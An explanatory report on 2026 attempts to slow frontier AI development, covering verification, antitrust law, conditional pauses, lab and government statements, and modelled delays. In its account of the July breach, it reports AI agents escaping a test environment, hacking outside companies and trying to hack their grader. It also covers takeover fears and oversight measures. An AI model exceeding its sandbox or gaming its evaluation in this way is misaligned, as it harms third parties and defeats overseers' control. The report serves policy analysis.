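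Checks on declared data centres cannot find hidden ones. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted American chips to China. If chips can cross borders unrecorded, an inspector cannot know how many a country has. A secret project would also need fewer chips as training methods improved. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The eight-month run in the example could therefore already produce a very capable model.

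Limits on how people use a finished model are harder to check than limits on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors would need extensive access and tight security to account for every time a model runs. It recommends keeping AI data centres separate from other computing and from military sites, so that inspections reveal fewer secrets.

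Governments may refuse to give inspectors access to AI models. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, writes that China cannot accept checks that let outsiders see a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or how developers trained it. It adds that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies through a treaty when it could regulate them itself. Cryptographic methods might let inspectors confirm facts about a model without seeing its weights, but they need more development.

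Whistleblowers and interviews require no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts they will be critical if countries need to check compliance soon. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%. People in a military project or an authoritarian state may also be too frightened to report.

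### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to stop

American companies that agreed to pause together might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some as illegal "per se", meaning that no justification can make them legal. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks like one.

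Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results.

The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. A company that pauses on its own does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and other developers should pause work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. According to Felstead, a formal agreement to do this could be illegal per se. Companies would have a better defence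 if each signed a separate contract with the same outside auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly argues that a court would treat companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own development timetable than if they agreed to slow down. Existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection.

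Some lawyers think the antitrust risk of agreeing to a pause is overstated. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition and are therefore lawful. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that it could be sued and lose. Private plaintiffs can win three times their damages, and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

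Critics also fear that companies would use safety to protect their profits. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson told people to be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. He thinks the combination would shut out new competitors. Companies that work together on a standard can also agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

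The mildest way for a government to permit a pause is to issue guidance. In 2014 US antitrust officials said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI safety. It notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates. In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, they had not replaced them by July 2026.

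Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The letter reassures companies somewhat, but it does not stop private lawsuits. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many thought that letters or other guidance would help. One objected that antitrust officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety.

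Congress could give companies firmer protection by passing an antitrust exemption. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress could also order developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such an order would also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary pause.

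A law could stop one dangerous model and still fall far short of a general pause, because every company could continue to build stronger ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft of this kind that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer.

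### Promises that depend on others

A company or country that fears stopping alone can promise to stop only if enough others do the same. In a stag hunt, this conditional promise removes much of the danger of trusting the other side, because it binds no one until enough others have made it too.

A treaty that takes effect only if every country signs may not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because it is hard to believe that the other countries would abandon a good deal if one stayed out. In the example where a cut costs 3.5, such a treaty would bring each of the ten countries 6.5 if all signed and nothing if any refused, so all ten should sign. But if nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would still gain 5.5 each by dropping the condition and going ahead. The tenth would receive 9 without making a cut, so it has good reason to refuse. Barrett emphasises that countries can renegotiate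 treaties and often do.

A high threshold also gives reluctant countries bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. When the United States pulled out, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Before they would ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. The treaty took effect in 2005, but granting such concessions had weakened it.

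Conditional offers have done little to change what other countries do about the climate. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted it too. They declined, and the Community dropped the idea. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries matched it, but settled for 8%. In 2007 the European Union promised a 20% cut on its own and 30% if others joined. Barrett doubted that this offer would work any better. If the other countries do not want the joint outcome enough to do their share, a promise to match them gives them nothing they value.

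Conditional promises may suit AI developers better if they are in a stag hunt and would prefer to stop together. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did is a start, but it does not bind the company. A binding version would have to name the rivals that must join, the work that must stop and the body that decides whether the condition has been met. If several companies exchanged such promises directly, a court could treat them as an agreement to limit output. A government could reduce that legal risk by collecting the promises and making them a legal requirement once enough companies had signed.

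The condition also has to apply throughout the pause. If it applied only at the start, a company could join, wait for its rivals to stop and then resume in secret. If each promise lapsed as soon as inspectors found a breach, a cheating company would soon lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint. But one false alarm could then restart the race, so the companies would need to agree in advance on how much evidence of a breach would release them from their promises.

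## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic declined to sign the letter (Banyan Hill, *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*).

Three years later, Amodei and several of his rivals were themselves calling for a slower pace. By early December 2026, Anthropic had delayed one training run and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on oversight, but the companies had not agreed on any limit to the pace of development.

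### Willing to stop if the others did

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if everyone joined. Amodei said he would also prefer more time, but he thought American companies could not slow down because foreign rivals were building the same technology at a similar speed and a deal with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he added, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Amodei was more pessimistic in an essay the same month, writing that others would go ahead regardless, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

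In February Anthropic dropped a commitment, part of its safety policy since 2023, to stop training stronger models if its precautions fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. A developer would reason this way in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if it did not trust its rivals.

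On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its Claude models now wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argued that Anthropic would never have to honour its offer to slow down if its rivals did, because one of them would never slow down.

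A conditional pledge is worth more if the rivals also want to stop, but someone has to be able to check that they have stopped, and in June nobody could.

### A breach and a petition

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

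Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its rivals did not pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September pause began. Pauses this short let a company repair a fault without falling far behind its rivals, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a long one.

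The breach was a warning shot, but it met only some of the conditions that Cappelen and colleagues set for one that leads to a ban. AI had clearly caused it, but it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and other companies could treat it as OpenAI's mistake. Amodei thought those companies should act as if it had happened to them, because similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

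At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The 1,171 people who signed an early version included Amodei and Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to word it.

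The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge could ease the mistrust that can keep both sides of a stag hunt racing, though signing a petition is too easy to prove much.

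In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, divided the petition's case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They did not think the evidence settled all three. They recommended that the government prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They would leave the decision on whether to slow down until later, because slowing down could delay new medicines.

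### Rivals agree and keep releasing models

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

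In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

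He still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
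2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. The first step was the only one a company could take without its rivals, and the only one that anyone adopted.

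AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The endorsements may have been sincere despite these releases. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and a company may finish much of the work on a model months before releasing it. Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from the public from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. But a company that wanted only its rivals to slow down would have behaved in much the same way.

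Progress was probably speeding up during these months. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. In November they concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion properly, although it agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves.

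On 22 November OpenAI followed with its proposal, which Altman backed, for limits based partly on perplexity. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had already argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody could measure where the frontier was.

### Washington's answer

The companies were asking for help from a government that thought slowing down was itself dangerous. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. President Trump also rejected a slowdown and repeatedly said that whoever won the AI race would win everything.

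If China would race no matter what the United States did, and losing would be as bad as Bessent believes, stopping alone would be a mistake in any of the games discussed earlier. Amodei accepts much of this argument and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The argument is weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that long.

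On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of oversight they promised:

- internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
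- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and noted that turning the steps into law might make sense later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

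None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Barrett's theory of treaties would predict this, since rivals readily sign an agreement that requires little beyond what they would do anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

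### China's answer

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted China to accept limits on AI while the United States tightened its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in November he also called for an end to Chinese companies' remote access to data centres.

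Amodei thinks export controls and a slower pace go together, because a longer lead gives American companies room to be careful. But the controls also give China a reason to refuse to slow down. He compared a limit on recursive self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. Those treaties worked between two powers of similar strength, whereas Amodei's plan would have China slow down while it was behind.

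He thought governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected testing models before release to be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

Chinese companies kept working on new models after Amodei's appeal. ChinaTalk's hosts named Zhipu and Moonshot as two examples, and Axios described Chinese models that anyone can download as closing the gap with American ones. China's government has shown interest in international rules of its own design. Its top diplomat said China was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The American and Chinese governments also took a small practical step in September, when the White House announced a hotline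 with China for reporting AI incidents.

This record gives some support to Bessent's prediction but doesn't test it. Washington never offered to slow down if China did, so nobody knows how Beijing would have replied.

### Anthropic's delay and its five principles

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlined a law based on five principles:

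1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
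4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** The government can block training or deployment if a model passes certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the fourth principle as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making AI more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. It has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

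Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a very different estimate of the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

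In the group's computer model, AI progress depends on computing power, human researchers and help from existing AI systems, which increases as those systems improve. The group estimates a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches a given level with and without the policy. Because many of the model's inputs are uncertain, the group uses a wide range of possible values and reports the median result.

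The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. During the six weeks, its staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use the best model they already have. They lose only the extra help that the next model would have given them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much that model would speed up research. If it would make research 6% faster, the company does in 42 days what it could have done in 39.6 days with the new model, so it falls 2.4 days behind. If it would make research 50% faster, the company falls 14 days behind.

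A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Each wait slows work on the next model, which then has its own wait. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates. The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that companies maintain the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| **One pretraining run starts six weeks late** | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
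| **14-day wait for each model** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| **14-day wait for each model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| **60–90-day wait for each model** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| **60–90-day wait for each model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate delays to superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Because they used the same model, their results do not independently support the AI Futures Project's figures, but they suggest that Amodei's proposals fall well short of the year or two he hoped to gain. The longer wait is more than four times as long as the shorter one but produces only 3.4 times as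 much delay, so a one-year delay would probably require each AI model to wait about six months or more.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right about the six weeks. Releasing a product six weeks late would be expensive for Anthropic, which might lose customers to a rival, even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If another company reached those capabilities first, the delay might not postpone them at all.

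### Too little, or too convenient

Several critics think the measures are far too small. Olle Häggström compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and repeated that the driver should stop. On his assumption that dangerous self-improvement is six generations of models away, 14 days per generation would add up to 12 weeks.

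Amodei would reply that the driver can use the extra time to see further. He and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time that takes. He thinks a year or two of safety research could make a large difference. Lifland and his colleagues believe that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than the American lead, and would therefore require a deal with China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In November, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, also called for a pause.

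Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei's essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

Other critics suspect that the companies are protecting themselves. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it, which he called a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would supervise officials with the power to halt AI.

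Anthropic's plans partly answer the first of Le Pogam's objections. The framework it published in June would cover only developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would be exempt until it became large, though it might then find the rules harder to meet than an established company would. Amodei also wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the rules. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

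Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears. But sincere people can still favour rules that happen to help them. New York legislator Alex Bores recommended looking at what companies lobby for, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

### The position in early December

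The accord of 29 September was still the only agreement between the main American developers and the government on how to oversee frontier AI. No company had promised another that it would limit its models or its pace of development, and China and the United States had agreed only on the hotline and further talks.

Congress had not passed a law that would slow or stop frontier AI. The proposals before it included Anthropic's draft, which would let a judge halt a model that threatened a catastrophe, and a plan to require kill switches on the most powerful models. Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. California's law on frontier AI was already in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect in January 2027. These state laws deal mainly with disclosure,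 incident reports and, in Illinois, audits at a later date. They do not limit how fast AI can be developed.

Outsiders had verified very little. Anthropic said it was giving six METR employees access like that of its own staff, but the company could set the terms of that access, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators, but reported that both withheld some of what "employee-like access" implied to protect their intellectual property.

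Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the six-week delay, since only the company knew the original date. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already said in its prospectus, filed on 26 October before its shares went on sale, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have exposed the company to legal action, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment by January, but it will make that judgement itself.
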